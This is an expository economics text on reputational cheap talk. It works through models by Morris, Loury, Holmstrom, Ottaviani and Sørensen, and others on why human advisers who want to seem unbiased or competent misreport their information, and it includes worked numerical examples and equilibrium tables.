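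An insider with no private information may still bluff by buying, announcing good news and selling after the price rises. Benabou and Laroque asked whether making insiders publish their trades would stop manipulative announcements. Gelsomini answers that it would not prevent manipulation, because a bluffer can use the published trade in place of the announcement.

An American rule on "short-swing" profits works better against bluffing. It makes a company's officers and directors give up any profit from reversing a trade within six months, so they cannot profit quickly from a bluff. But an insider with real information may also want to reverse her trade when the price has overshot. The rule discourages that second trade, which would have shown investors the overshoot once it was published. When she cares enough about future profits to be truthful anyway, the rule is unnecessary and can leave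 prices further from the asset's true value.

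## Why would an unbiased adviser lie?

Sobel, and Benabou and Laroque, assume that a good adviser always tells the truth. In Morris's model, she may lie even though she wants exactly what the listener wants.

In Morris's example, a social scientist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to deal with racism. If she says so, the policy maker will give her view some weight, because he thinks she is probably not a racist. But a racist would say the same, so he will also become more suspicious of her and discount her advice on other subjects. If those subjects matter enough to her, she will recommend affirmative action even though she thinks it is a mistake. The policy maker can foresee this, so he learns little even when a social scientist sincerely recommends affirmative action, because he can't tell whether she believes in it or is protecting her reputation.

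### Loury on self-censorship

Morris's model develops an idea from the economist Glenn Loury's *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994). Listeners in politics rarely know a speaker's real aims, so they ask "What type of person would say such a thing?" as well as whether the argument is sound. Loury considers this reasoning a vital defence, though high-minded people disapprove of it, because a speaker who shares our aims has less reason to manipulate us.

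He argues that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly also the ones who most want to stay in good standing with it. Suppose the community shuns anyone whose speech offends those values. A person who speaks offensively anyway has shown that he doesn't much mind being shunned, so he is less likely to share the values. This inference can sustain itself. Faithful members avoid the offensive remark because they know how others will take it. The remark then comes mostly from unfaithful people, so listeners are right to suspect anyone who makes it.

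One of Loury's examples is the campaign in the 1980s to make American universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. There was a reasonable concern that economic pressure would hurt black South Africans, but the most visible proponent of that argument was the South African government. A liberal university president who had doubts about selling could not voice them without seeming to obstruct the struggle against apartheid. Loury compares such people to savers who hoard good coins and spend bad ones. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves to avoid being mistaken for zealots, which makes public debate more polarised than public opinion.

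Loury didn't write a formal model. In an early draft, Morris (1997) points out that Loury does not explain where a community's norms of speech come from or examine the harm self-censorship does. Morris addresses both points by giving the speaker information that the listener needs. If she withholds it, he makes a worse decision. The equilibrium determines which statements damage her reputation. Morris sets aside a harmless kind of political correctness, in which speakers choose more acceptable words but listeners still understand what they mean.

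The motive differs too, because Loury's speakers fear ostracism, whereas Morris's adviser, a social scientist, fears only that the listener will stop taking her advice. The word "instrumental" in the title of Morris (1998), *An Instrumental Theory of Political Correctness*, refers to this motive. According to the Hoover Institution, Loury's answer in a later book is that people should be braver. Fryer (2024), in *The Economics of Political Correctness*, retells Morris's argument with a professor who advises a politician on diversity programmes, and suspects that some academics are too cowardly to study controversial questions. But Morris's adviser lies to make later policies better, not because she lacks courage, so an appeal to be brave gives her no reason to stop.

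### The two-period game

In each of two periods, a new state ω is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the adviser's signal matches it with probability γ, which is above 1/2 but below 1. She says "0" or "1", the listener picks a number a, and then everyone sees the state. The listener loses x1(a − ω)² in the first period and x2(a − ω)² in the second. A good adviser has the same losses. A bad adviser wants a higher number whatever the state, and her payoff is y1a in the first period and y2a in the second. The adviser's reputation starts at λ.

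The message "1" is always the one a bad adviser wants the listener to believe. In the affirmative-action example it is advice against the policy, and for the financial adviser it is "buy". *Multiple Advisors with Reputation* (Cho, 2006) gives the example of a patient who worries that his doctor is too fond of surgery. A good doctor who thinks he needs an operation may prescribe medicine instead, so that he will trust her next time.

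### The last period

In the last period, neither type has a reputation to protect. If the listener pays attention to the messages, a bad adviser says "1" whatever her signal. A good adviser reports her signal, because she wants him to choose well. He therefore knows that "0" comes from a good adviser with a low signal, and he chooses 1 − γ. After "1" he can't be sure which type he is hearing, and by Bayes' rule he chooses

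A(λ) = (1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ).

With γ = 3/4, this is 0.5 if he is certain that she is bad, 0.58 if λ = 1/2, and 0.75 if he is certain that she is good.

A bad adviser's payoff is y2A(λ), which rises with her reputation. To find a good adviser's loss, note that the best action after a high signal is γ. Even that action has an average squared error of γ(1 − γ), because the signal may be wrong, and choosing A(λ) instead adds (γ − A(λ))². After a low signal the listener chooses the best action, so there is no extra error. Since half of all signals are high, a good adviser's expected loss is

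x2[γ(1 − γ) + (γ − A(λ))²/2].

It falls as her reputation improves, because A(λ) gets closer to γ. Both types therefore want the listener to trust them in the last period, the unbiased adviser so that she can inform him and the biased adviser so that she can push his action up.

Babbling is also an equilibrium in the last period. If the players expected it, a reputation would be worth nothing to either type, and neither would protect its reputation in the first period. Morris therefore assumes that advice in the last period is informative.

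### Which messages damage a reputation?

Suppose for now that a good adviser also tells the truth in the first period. A bad adviser can't always tell the truth in equilibrium. If she did, the listener would learn nothing about her type from either message, so saying "1" would not hurt her reputation. It would still raise his action, so she would say it every time. The same reasoning rules out any equilibrium in which bad advisers say "1" no more often than good ones.

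A bad adviser always says "1" after a high signal, and after a low signal she lies with probability p > 0. The listener then updates the adviser's reputation.

| Message | State | Adviser's new reputation |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | 1 | λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)p]) |
| "1" | 0 | λ(1 − γ) / (λ(1 − γ) + (1 − λ)[1 − γ + γp]) |
| "0" | 1 | λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p)) |
| "0" | 0 | λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p)) |

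Saying "1" leaves the adviser's reputation below λ whether or not she is right. When the state is 1, a good adviser says "1" with probability γ. A bad adviser says it with probability γ + (1 − γ)p, because she sometimes says it when her signal is wrongly low. Even a correct "1" is therefore evidence that the adviser is bad. A wrong "1" hurts her reputation more, because a good adviser is less likely to say "1" when the state is 0. Even an adviser who knew that the state was 1 would improve her reputation by saying "0".

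If the adviser says "0", her reputation doesn't depend on whether she was right. Both types say "0" only when they have a low signal, so they are wrong equally often when they say it.

In Benabou and Laroque's model, accuracy is a sign of honesty because the opportunist misreports in both directions, whereas Morris's bad adviser lies in only one direction, and everyone knows which one.

### A worked example

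Take γ = 3/4, λ = 1/2 and y1 = y2, and suppose that a bad adviser always says "1" (p = 1). After "1" the listener chooses 7/12, or about 0.58, and after "0" he chooses 1/4. The adviser's reputation after a correct "1" is

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 3/7,

and after a wrong "1" it is

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5.

After "0" it is 1, because a bad adviser never says "0".

A bad adviser wants to say "1" after a low signal because it raises today's action by 7/12 − 1/4 = 1/3. In the second period, the listener's action after "1" will be 0.75 if the adviser's reputation is 1, 0.568 if it is 3/7 and 0.528 if it is 1/5. After a low signal, the adviser thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the state is 1, so if she says "1" now, she expects a later action of 1/4 × 0.568 + 3/4 × 0.528 = 0.538. Lying therefore lowers the later action she expects by 0.75 − 0.538 = 0.212 but raises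 today's by 0.333, so she lies if both periods matter equally to her. She would sometimes tell the truth only if the second period mattered to her more than about 1.6 times as much as the first.

A good adviser with a high signal would like the listener to choose 3/4. If she says "1", he chooses 7/12, which is 1/6 too low. If she says "0", he chooses 1/4, which is 1/2 too low. Telling the truth therefore saves her

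x1(1/4 − 1/36) = 0.222x1

in the first period. It costs her something in the second, when a damaged reputation makes the listener too cautious after a high signal. By the formula for her loss, the extra error is 0 if her reputation is 1, (0.75 − 0.568)²/2 = 0.0165 if it is 3/7, and (0.75 − 0.528)²/2 = 0.0247 if it is 1/5. She thinks there is a 3/4 chance that her "1" will prove correct, so she expects to lose

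x2(3/4 × 0.0165 + 1/4 × 0.0247) = 0.0186x2.

She tells the truth if 0.0186x2 is no more than 0.222x1, which means that x2 can be at most about 12 times x1.

The limit is this high partly because reputation affects a good adviser's later influence only when she has a high signal, which is half the time. Twelve times is a lot if the adviser expects only one later decision, but perhaps not if she expects the listener to consult her for years. Morris also analyses a game that never ends, in which even a very patient good adviser might not tell the truth.

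The limit depends on how much the listener initially trusts the adviser. The next table keeps γ = 3/4 and y1 = y2, so bad advisers still always say "1".

| Starting reputation | After a correct "1" | After a wrong "1" | Largest x2 ÷ x1 at which a good adviser tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 84 |

An adviser with a good reputation can say "1" and keep the listener's trust. An adviser the listener already suspects of bias gains more from saying "0", which would show that she is unbiased, and less from telling the truth, which he would half ignore. So unbiased advisers are most likely to hide their views when listeners are already suspicious.

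The limit is also higher when bad advisers take more care to look good. Suppose that λ is 1/2 again, but that a bad adviser cares ten times as much about the second period as about the first. She then lies after a low signal only about 29 per cent of the time. Saying "1" therefore hurts an adviser's reputation less, and saying "0" no longer proves that she is good but raises her reputation only to 0.58. A good adviser gains less by saying "0", so she tells the truth until x2 is about 48 times x1.

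### When no information gets through

So far the good adviser has either told the truth or had a reason not to. Morris's first proposition covers every informative equilibrium of the first period, including those in which she lies some of the time:

- A good adviser always says "0" after a low signal, and says "1" with positive probability after a high one.
- A bad adviser says "1" more often than a good one.
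- Saying "0" raises an adviser's reputation and saying "1" lowers it, whatever the state turns out to be.

His second proposition is that if x2 is large enough relative to x1, the first period has no informative equilibrium. This is stronger than the result in the worked example, where truth-telling stopped being an equilibrium at a ratio of 12. Good advisers in that example might lie only sometimes, so their messages could still carry some information.

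Morris's appendix therefore has two thresholds for x1/x2. A truthful equilibrium exists if and only if the ratio is at or above the higher threshold, and babbling is the only equilibrium when the ratio is at or below the lower one. Between the two, there may be *mixed* equilibria, in which a good adviser with a high signal is indifferent between the messages and chooses each with some probability.

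To see what a mixed equilibrium requires, suppose good advisers in the worked example report only some of their high signals. The next table shows how the listener responds, and what an individual good adviser with a high signal then gains in the first period and loses in the second by telling the truth.

| High signals that good advisers report | Action after "0" | Action after "1" | First-period gain from truth | Second-period loss from truth | x2 ÷ x1 at which she is indifferent |
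|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.222x1 | 0.019x2 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.177x1 | 0.019x2 | 9.1 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.142x1 | 0.020x2 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.118x1 | 0.021x2 | 5.6 |

In the first three rows, bad advisers always say "1". In the last row, they say "0" after about 4 per cent of their low signals.

Each row describes a mixed equilibrium (or, in the first row, the limit of truthful ones) for the ratio in its last column. If x2 is seven times x1, for example, good advisers report 80 per cent of their high signals in one equilibrium. Babbling is also an equilibrium at that ratio, and so is truth-telling, because seven is less than 12. Which one occurs depends on what the listener expects. If he expected good advisers to report only 70 per cent of their high signals, each good adviser would prefer to report none.

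Lying becomes more attractive as more good advisers do it. When some of them say "0" after a high signal, the listener treats "0" as weaker evidence of a low state, so a false "0" misleads him less. A larger share of the advisers who say "1" are also bad, so saying "1" does more harm to an adviser's reputation.

For this reason, the worked example has no mixed equilibria between the two thresholds. A good adviser is indifferent only at ratios below 12, whether bad advisers always say "1" or sometimes say "0". So once x2 exceeds about 12 times x1, advice goes straight from fully truthful to empty. With these numbers, the lower threshold in Morris's proof guarantees babbling only when x2 is at least about 700 times x1. That is enough to prove the proposition, but it is a poor guide to the ratio at which information is lost.

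The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that x1 is tiny compared with x2 but that messages are still informative. A good adviser with a high signal must sometimes be willing to say "1", and since she gains very little from it today, she must lose very little reputation by saying it. That is possible only if bad advisers send nearly the same messages as good ones. But then the listener chooses a higher action after "1" than after "0" (at least 0.6 compared with at most 0.5 when γ = 3/4). A bad adviser could therefore raise his action substantially while losing almost no reputation, so she would say "1" every time. Her messages would then no longer be nearly the same as a good adviser's, which is a contradiction.

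Morris notes that this is the reverse of what happens when signals require a sacrifice. A person who badly wants to prove something about herself can then usually do so by making a sacrifice that others would not. If the listener let the adviser make the decision, for instance, a good adviser could choose an action so low that no bad adviser would copy it. In cheap talk, a good adviser who falsely says "0" sacrifices only the listener's accuracy today, and only to the extent that he believes her. The more eager good advisers are to distinguish themselves by saying "0", the less he believes it, and the less anyone sacrifices by saying it. In the end, bad advisers say "0" as often as good ones, so it no longer distinguishes them.

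### Is much lost?

Information disappears in this model only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones. Morris concedes that reputation therefore suppresses information when losing it does the least harm. In the worked example, the listener's average squared error in the first period is 0.229 if good advisers tell the truth and 0.25 if everyone babbles, so he loses very little on a minor decision. In a footnote to the 1997 draft, Morris suggests that this might explain why people report so much political correctness in universities, given the old saying that academic disputes are heated because so little is at stake.

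Babbling in the first period also hurts the listener in the second. If good advisers told the truth in the first period, he would learn something about who was advising him, and his average squared error in the second period would fall from 0.229 to 0.225. The difference is small, but it applies to the more important decision. If x2 is 20 times x1, babbling increases his loss by 0.021x1 in the first period and 0.088x1 in the second. So good advisers who say "0" to keep their influence over the important decision together make that decision worse. Morris also finds that whether the listener would be better off unable to learn about his adviser at all depends on the stakes.

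A decision can also matter a great deal to the people it affects but be less important to the adviser than their later work. An expert who expects to advise on dozens of policies may treat each one as less important than the ones still to come.

In Morris's model, political correctness cannot push decisions in the approved direction on average, contrary to a common complaint about it. The listener's action equals the probability he gives to the high state, and by Bayes' rule the average of that probability must equal his prior, 1/2. In the truthful equilibrium of the worked example, he hears "1" three-quarters of the time and "0" one-quarter of the time, and 3/4 × 7/12 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/2. When everyone babbles, he always chooses 1/2. Someone who wanted a high action but did not know which type of adviser the listener had would therefore expect the same action in either case. A bad adviser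 knows her own type and expects 7/12 in the truthful equilibrium, because she always says "1", but good advisers bring the average back down to 1/2.

The listener's action fits the state less well when everyone babbles. In the truthful equilibrium, he chooses 0.54 on average when the state is 1 and 0.46 when it is 0. With babbling, he chooses 0.5 in both cases. He therefore adopts too much affirmative action if it is a poor policy and too little if it is a good one. Someone who looked only at the cases where it is a poor policy would see a bias towards it.

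This result depends on a listener who knows how much pressure advisers are under and corrects for it. Fryer used AI to score the conclusions of papers on race and sex in six leading economics journals since 2006, and found that they leaned left by more than two to one. He notes that the evidence may have pointed that way, or that authors and editors may have avoided unwelcome findings. If they did avoid them, a reader who understood the pressure would discount the published conclusions and would not be misled on average, though he would know less than the researchers did. A reader who took the conclusions at face value, as no one in Morris's model does, would end up with biased beliefs.

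## Why does an adviser who wants to look competent misreport?

Morris's adviser withholds what she knows because a biased adviser would say the same thing. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider an adviser who does not care what the listener decides, so he has no reason to doubt her motives. She only wants him to think that she is well informed, and he will later compare her report with the facts. In most cases she could do better by misreporting, even though telling him exactly what she knows seems to give her the best chance of being right.

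### Career concerns

The model grew out of work on managers. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999, written in 1982) examined the economist Eugene Fama's claim that managers work hard even without bonuses because they care about their reputation in the labour market. In Holmstrom's model, a manager's output is the sum of his talent, his effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented he is. Employers pay him what they expect him to produce, so he works harder to seem more talented.

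Employers foresee this. If they expect an effort of 3 and see an output of 10, they credit him with 7 for talent and luck. He "cannot fool the market", but he still has to make the effort they expect, because an effort of 2 would reduce output to 9 and the credit to 6. Once employers know his talent well, he has little reason to impress them, so Fama's claim holds only under narrow assumptions. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the paper without changing its main conclusions.

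Concern for reputation does more damage when the manager chooses investments, because each investment also tests his talent. Suppose that a project will either earn the firm 1 or lose it 1. If the manager is talented, the project will succeed with probability s. If he is not, it will succeed half the time. Only he observes s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He and the firm both think he is as likely to be talented as not. The firm wants him to invest whenever s is above 1/2.

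If employers expect him to do so, a success raises his reputation from 0.5 to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.33. His expected reputation stays at 0.5 only if the project has a 62.5 per cent chance of success, which requires an s of 0.75. That is the average s among the projects employers expect him to undertake, and any project below the average lowers his expected reputation. If they expected him to invest only above 0.75, he would want an s of at least 0.875. Each higher cutoff they expected would lead him to want a still higher one, so in the only equilibrium he never invests.

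Holmstrom's manager can avoid the test by rejecting a project, because nobody finds out how it would have done. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, study advisers who similarly put their reputation at risk only when they recommend the risky option. Eminent advisers recommend that option less often than junior ones if the harm from failure, relative to the gain from success, grows with reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen's adviser can't avoid the test this way, because the listener learns the state whatever she says.

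### Two signals

In the earlier example, the adviser's signal matches the state with probability (1 + t)/2, and she is equally likely to be able (t = 0.8) or weak (t = 0.2). Her expected ability, Et, is 1/2. If the listener expects her to report her signal, her reputation (the probability that she is able) rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when she proves right and falls to 0.2 when she proves wrong, whichever message she sends. She will therefore send whichever message is more likely to prove right.

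After a low signal, the odds of a high state against a low one are q(1 − Et) to (1 − q)(1 + Et). The low state is at least as likely if q(1 − Et) ≤ (1 − q)(1 + Et), which simplifies to q ≤ (1 + Et)/2. The same calculation for a high signal gives q ≥ (1 − Et)/2. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if and only if

(1 − Et)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + Et)/2.

The upper limit is also the average accuracy of her signal, so she is honest only if her signal is at least as reliable as the prior. With Et = 1/2, the prior must lie between 0.25 and 0.75 for her to be honest.

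Suppose instead that q = 0.8. After a low signal, the high state still has probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or about 0.57. If the listener expected honesty, the adviser would do better to say "high", so honesty is not an equilibrium. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the only equilibrium is babbling. The table shows what an adviser with a low signal expects if the listener believes her, and how much the listener loses from her silence.

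| Prior (q) | Chance that the state is high after a low signal | Expected reputation if she says "low" | Expected reputation if she says "high" | Listener's average squared error if advisers were honest | Listener's average squared error in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.7 | 44% | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| 0.8 | 57% | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.132 | 0.160 |
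| 0.9 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.090 |

The third column falls because a surprising signal suggests that the adviser is weak. When the state is probably high, an able adviser seldom gets a low signal, while a weak one often does. At q = 0.8, an adviser who gets a low signal should lower her estimate of the chance that she is able from 0.5 to 0.37. If she reports the signal, the listener will do the same.

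The lost information matters only to some listeners. A listener who has to bet on the likelier state loses nothing, because at q = 0.8 he would bet on "high" even after an honest "low". But an investor who buys only when he is at least 70 per cent sure that the state is high would not have bought if the adviser had reported her low signal.

### Signals that vary in strength

With only two possible signals, the adviser can lie only by reporting the opposite of her signal. That is a big lie, and at q = 0.7 it would leave her worse off. Most real evidence comes in degrees, which makes smaller lies possible. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out a case in which both the state and the signal follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

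Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent next year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecaster has a private signal of growth, and its error also has a standard deviation of 2 points. If her signal is 6, her best estimate is 4, halfway between the signal and the public expectation. A listener who expects an honest forecast and hears "4" infers that her signal was 6. He later judges her ability by how close that signal was to actual growth, because able forecasters have more accurate signals.

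Her signal is 6, but she expects growth of 4, so she expects her signal to look too high. She would rather he thought her signal was 4. An honest forecaster with a signal of 4 would forecast 3, so she forecasts 3. This lowers the average squared gap between growth and the signal he infers, from 6 to 2.

In general, let μ be the public expectation, and let ν and τ be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the public information and of her signal. Her honest forecast gives her signal a weight of w = τ/(τ + ν). If the listener believes her, her best forecast is

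w²s + (1 − w²)μ,

which is closer to the public expectation because w² is smaller than w.

An adviser's forecast combines what everybody knows with what only she knows, and the listener wants to learn how good her private information is. If he could commit to judging her only by comparing "4" with actual growth, she would do best to say "4". Because he judges her private information instead, she is tempted to misreport. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains that if a forecaster could pass off her whole prediction as private information, she would seem even better informed than she is.

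### Why full honesty fails

Ottaviani and Sørensen's first proposition shows that the forecaster's problem is general. When signals vary continuously and reveal something about ability once the listener compares them with the state, honesty is impossible over any range of signals, however small, for an "open and dense" set of priors and payoffs. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change in the prior or the payoff can destroy an honest equilibrium, and "open" means that a small enough change can't restore honesty where it fails.

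The proof begins with a condition that honest reporting must satisfy. Let V(m|s) be the payoff an adviser with signal s expects from reporting m when the listener believes her. If she is honest over a range of signals, she must not gain from slightly changing her report at any signal in that range, so the slope of V with respect to m must be zero at m = s. That slope is an average over the possible states. A slight exaggeration would help her reputation in some states and hurt it in others, and the expected gains and losses must cancel exactly.

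The adviser's gains and losses from exaggerating might cancel for one particular prior. But if the prior shifts slightly towards a state in which exaggeration helps, she gains on average by exaggerating. The gains and losses still cancel after every small shift only if a slight change in the report has no effect on her payoff in any state. That payoff is an average over her possible abilities, weighted by how much she values being thought to have each one. If the effect is still zero after every small change in those values, a slight change in the report cannot alter the listener's beliefs about her ability.

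The exception to the proposition is therefore a range of signals within which the exact signal gives no further information about ability. In that range, the probability density of signal s in state ω for an adviser of ability t has the form K(t)κ(s|ω). Ability affects how often her signal falls in the range, but not how signals within it relate to the state. Misreporting one signal in the range as another therefore neither helps nor harms her reputation.

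A signal may also have one part that reflects ability and another that doesn't. For example, an analyst may have heard from a friend that a factory has closed, which any analyst with that friend would know, and also formed her own view of the company's prospects. In one equilibrium, she reports the closure honestly and conveys nothing about her own view. If what she says about the prospects also carries information, she may misreport the closure, because her report of it changes what the listener expects her view to be.

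Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *Supplementary Material on Reputational Cheap Talk*, show in one version of the model that an adviser who also cared about the listener's decision would still not be fully honest, however little weight she gave to her reputation. A small enough lie does almost no harm to the decision and noticeably helps her reputation. For example, if the forecaster says "3.9" instead of "4", the average squared error of a listener who acts on her forecast rises by only 0.01. But the signal he infers falls from 6 to 5.8, so the squared distance between it and the growth she expects falls from 4 to 3.24.

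The proposition rules out only perfect honesty. It does not establish how large the lies would be or how much information would be lost, and in some cases both could be small.

### Which way does the adviser lean?

A further result gives the direction in which an adviser would like to shade her report if the listener believed her. Let f(s|t,ω) be the density of signal s for an adviser of ability t in state ω, f(s|ω) its average over abilities, and v(t) the value to her of being thought to have ability t. With subscripts for slopes, her marginal gain from reporting a slightly higher signal is

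V_m(s|s) = cov[ v(t), f_s(s|t,ω)/f(s|t,ω) − f_s(s|ω)/f(s|ω) | s ].

Each ratio is the percentage change in the density when the signal rises slightly. The covariance is positive if a slightly higher signal would be more typical of an able adviser, relative to the average adviser. The adviser wants to report a higher signal than she has if the covariance is positive, and a lower one if it is negative.

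Ottaviani and Sørensen apply the formula to a signal that runs from −1 to 1. Its sign shows which state it favours and its size shows how strongly. If the two states are −1 and 1, the density is (1 + sωt)/2, and the covariance has the same sign as

q/(1 + sEt) − (1 − q)/(1 − sEt).

This is zero at s = (2q − 1)/Et, positive below that point and negative above it, so all advisers want to shade their reports towards the same signal. With Et = 1/2, that signal is 0 when q = 1/2 and 0.4 when q = 0.6. In the second case, an adviser with a signal of 0.9 would understate it, and one with a signal of 0.1 would exaggerate it. When q reaches 0.75, the signal they shade towards is 1, the strongest possible signal for the high state. Above 0.75, every adviser wants to overstate the evidence for what everyone already believes. The two-signal case has the same limit of 0.75.

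When the two states are equally likely, an adviser's best misreport is always between her true signal and 0, which is an uninformative signal. Take an adviser with a signal of 0.8, who thinks that the high state has a probability of 0.7. If she reports honestly, her expected reputation is 0.5, as it is for an honest adviser with any other signal. If she reports a signal of about 0.42, her reputation will be 0.55 if the state is high and 0.42 if it is low. An adviser who really had a signal of 0.42 would give the high state a probability of only 0.6, and would expect a reputation of 0.5 from this report. The adviser with a signal of 0.8 thinks the high state is more likely, so she expects 0.513. This gain is small, but it is enough to make her misreport because she gets no separate benefit from being honest.

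The bias is also towards the prior whenever the signal is distributed symmetrically around the state and the prior is symmetric with a single peak, as in the forecasting example. An extreme signal is then probably due partly to error, which the adviser wants to hide. This result doesn't hold for every kind of signal, and the argument assumes that she doesn't know her own ability. If she knew that she was able, she might want to exaggerate.

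### When honesty survives

Ottaviani and Sørensen describe two special cases in which an adviser reports continuous signals honestly even though they bear on her ability. In the *dichotomous* case, she sees the state exactly with probability t and otherwise sees a random draw unrelated to it, and she can't tell which. Suppose the listener wants an exact figure, such as the amount of oil in a field. With the two ability levels used above, her reputation becomes 0.8 if her figure proves exactly right and 0.2 if it doesn't. Only the figure she saw has any chance of being exactly right, so she reports it even if it seems absurd.

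In the other case, the *uniform* case, nobody knows beforehand which answer is more likely. For example, a lost ship could lie in any direction from port with equal probability. An adviser's signal is a compass bearing, and the true bearing is more likely to be near it than far from it. She reports her signal because there is no expected direction to shade it towards. If the possible answers lay on a range with two ends instead of a circle, there would be a middle to shade towards.

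Both cases remove the conflict between public and private information. The forecaster's temptation to lie likewise disappears as her signal becomes perfect or as public information vanishes. If public information were a hundredth as precise as her signal, her honest forecast after a signal of 6 would be 5.96. If the listener believed her, her best lie would be 5.92.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) questions a different assumption, that the adviser's reputation is itself her reward. In its model, a judge hears from an expert who knows the state and a quack who knows nothing, and each wants to be chosen. The judge has rough information of her own and can rule out any claim too far from it. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack imitates the overall pattern of true answers. If the judge can rule out one claim, she chooses the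 other speaker. If both claims are possible, she is indifferent between the speakers but favours the one who made the more extreme claim.

The judge's habit of favouring extreme claims supports honesty, because a quack would otherwise stick to moderate claims, which she can rule out less often. Hörner and Onuchic find that if she tossed a coin instead, advisers would again be drawn towards expected answers. She can favour extreme claims only because she makes a choice. A listener who merely forms a belief about ability cannot do the same, since Bayes' rule determines that belief. The impossibility result therefore applies best to advisers who want esteem for its own sake or whose pay depends on the listener's opinion of them, and less well to those competing to be picked.

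### Why the listener is not fooled

So far the listener has believed whatever the adviser says. Suppose instead he realises that an adviser with a signal of 6 will forecast 3, so he infers a signal of 6 when he hears "3". She is then no better off than if she had been honest. She still wants him to think her signal was 4, so she now has to say "2.5". If he allows for this too, she will say "2.25". She has a reason to change her forecast as long as he can work out her signal from it.

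Holmstrom's employers do not face this problem, because the manager dislikes effort and at some point does not want to work any harder, so they can subtract the effort they expect. An adviser loses nothing by shading her forecast a little more, so she always wants to shade it further. No equilibrium therefore lets the listener recover her exact signal, and some advisers with different signals must send the same message.

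For example, the forecaster can say only whether her signal is above or below 2. If she says "above", the listener expects growth of 3.13, the correct average for all the forecasters who would say so. That is too low for a forecaster with a signal of 6, whose own estimate is 4, and too high for one with a signal of 2.5, whose own estimate is 2.25. These errors cancel for any message in equilibrium because the listener averages over everyone who would send it. But the message leaves out some of what the forecaster knows, so his average squared error is 2.73, compared with 2 if she could report honestly and 4 with no forecast.

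Advisers as a group gain nothing from misreporting, since their average reputation is the same in every equilibrium. Listeners make worse decisions, and future employers learn less about who is able. Marinovic and colleagues call it a paradox that wanting to look like a good forecaster leads to poor forecasts. They mention a report in *The Economist* that some London dustmen had predicted the economy surprisingly well, presumably because they had no reputation as forecasters to protect. The story is more a joke than evidence, since a few dustmen could have been lucky.

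A listener who took forecasts at face value would make systematic errors. A forecaster who expected growth of 4 would tell him "3", and one who expected zero would tell him "1". Booms and slumps would both tend to be larger than forecast.

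## How much can a competence-seeking adviser convey, and do more advisers help?

The forecaster who can say only "above 2" or "below 2" conveys the direction of her evidence but not its strength. The listener would learn more if the forecaster could also say "far above" and "far below". But in the model Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) present in *Professional advice*, an adviser can credibly use at most two messages, and for most priors she can't credibly use even two.

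### Direction but not strength

The signal again runs from −1 to 1, with density (1 + sωt)/2. Suppose that the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and that the adviser is equally likely to be able (t = 0.8) or weak (t = 0.2). Since she can't credibly report every signal, advisers with a range of signals must share each message. The listener judges the sender by the average signal in that range, m. Once he sees the state, the probability that she is able becomes

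1/2 + 0.15mω/(1 + 0.5mω).

A stronger message is a bigger gamble, because it helps her more if she is right and hurts her more if she is wrong. An adviser with signal s weighs the two states by her own probabilities, and her expected reputation comes to

1/2 + 0.075m(s − m)/(1 − m²/4).

If m is positive, she gains when her signal is stronger than the average for the message and loses when it is weaker.

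This rules out a third message. Suppose advisers say "probably high" for signals between 0 and 0.5 and "almost certainly high" for signals above 0.5, so the average signals behind the two messages are 0.25 and 0.75. An adviser with a signal of exactly 0.5 would have to be indifferent between the messages, or others with signals close to hers would switch. But she has the strongest evidence of those who say "probably high" and the weakest of those who say "almost certainly high". She expects a reputation of 0.505 from saying "probably high" and only 0.484 from saying "almost certainly high". Moving the boundary doesn't help, because whoever is at the new boundary faces the same problem, so there can be only one message on each side. Ottaviani and Sørensen's proof extends this to other priors and to more than two states.

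Two messages can work here, with advisers who have positive signals saying "high" and the rest saying "low". An adviser with a signal of 0 expects a reputation of 0.48 from either message. She would rather say "I don't know" and keep her reputation at 0.5, but if the listener accepted that answer, advisers with somewhat stronger signals would prefer it too. However many advisers gave it, those with slightly stronger signals would want to do the same, until every adviser said "I don't know".

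The listener loses fairly little by hearing only the direction. With the states relabelled 0 and 1, his average squared error is 0.25 without advice, 0.234 when he hears only the direction and 0.229 with full honesty, so the direction alone gives him about three-quarters of the benefit of full honesty.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an adviser's signal is informative with probability t and otherwise a random draw, with all values equally likely. They acknowledge that the exact limit of two messages depends on this uniform density, and they offer another density, 5/12 + s²/4, as an example that allows three. That density favours extreme signals and doesn't work, because an adviser at the boundary would strictly prefer the middle message. A density that slightly favours moderate signals does allow three messages, because a moderate signal then suggests a lack of information. With 31/60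 − s²/20, for instance, advisers can say "high" above 0.805, "low" below −0.805 and "don't know" in between. This density stays between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the original model's constant 0.5, so a small change is enough to add a message.

An adviser who cares about the listener's decision as well as her own reputation may not be able to convey more than one who cares only about reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that she is still limited to two messages if she gives her reputation enough weight, except that a third is possible when the expected state is exactly 0.

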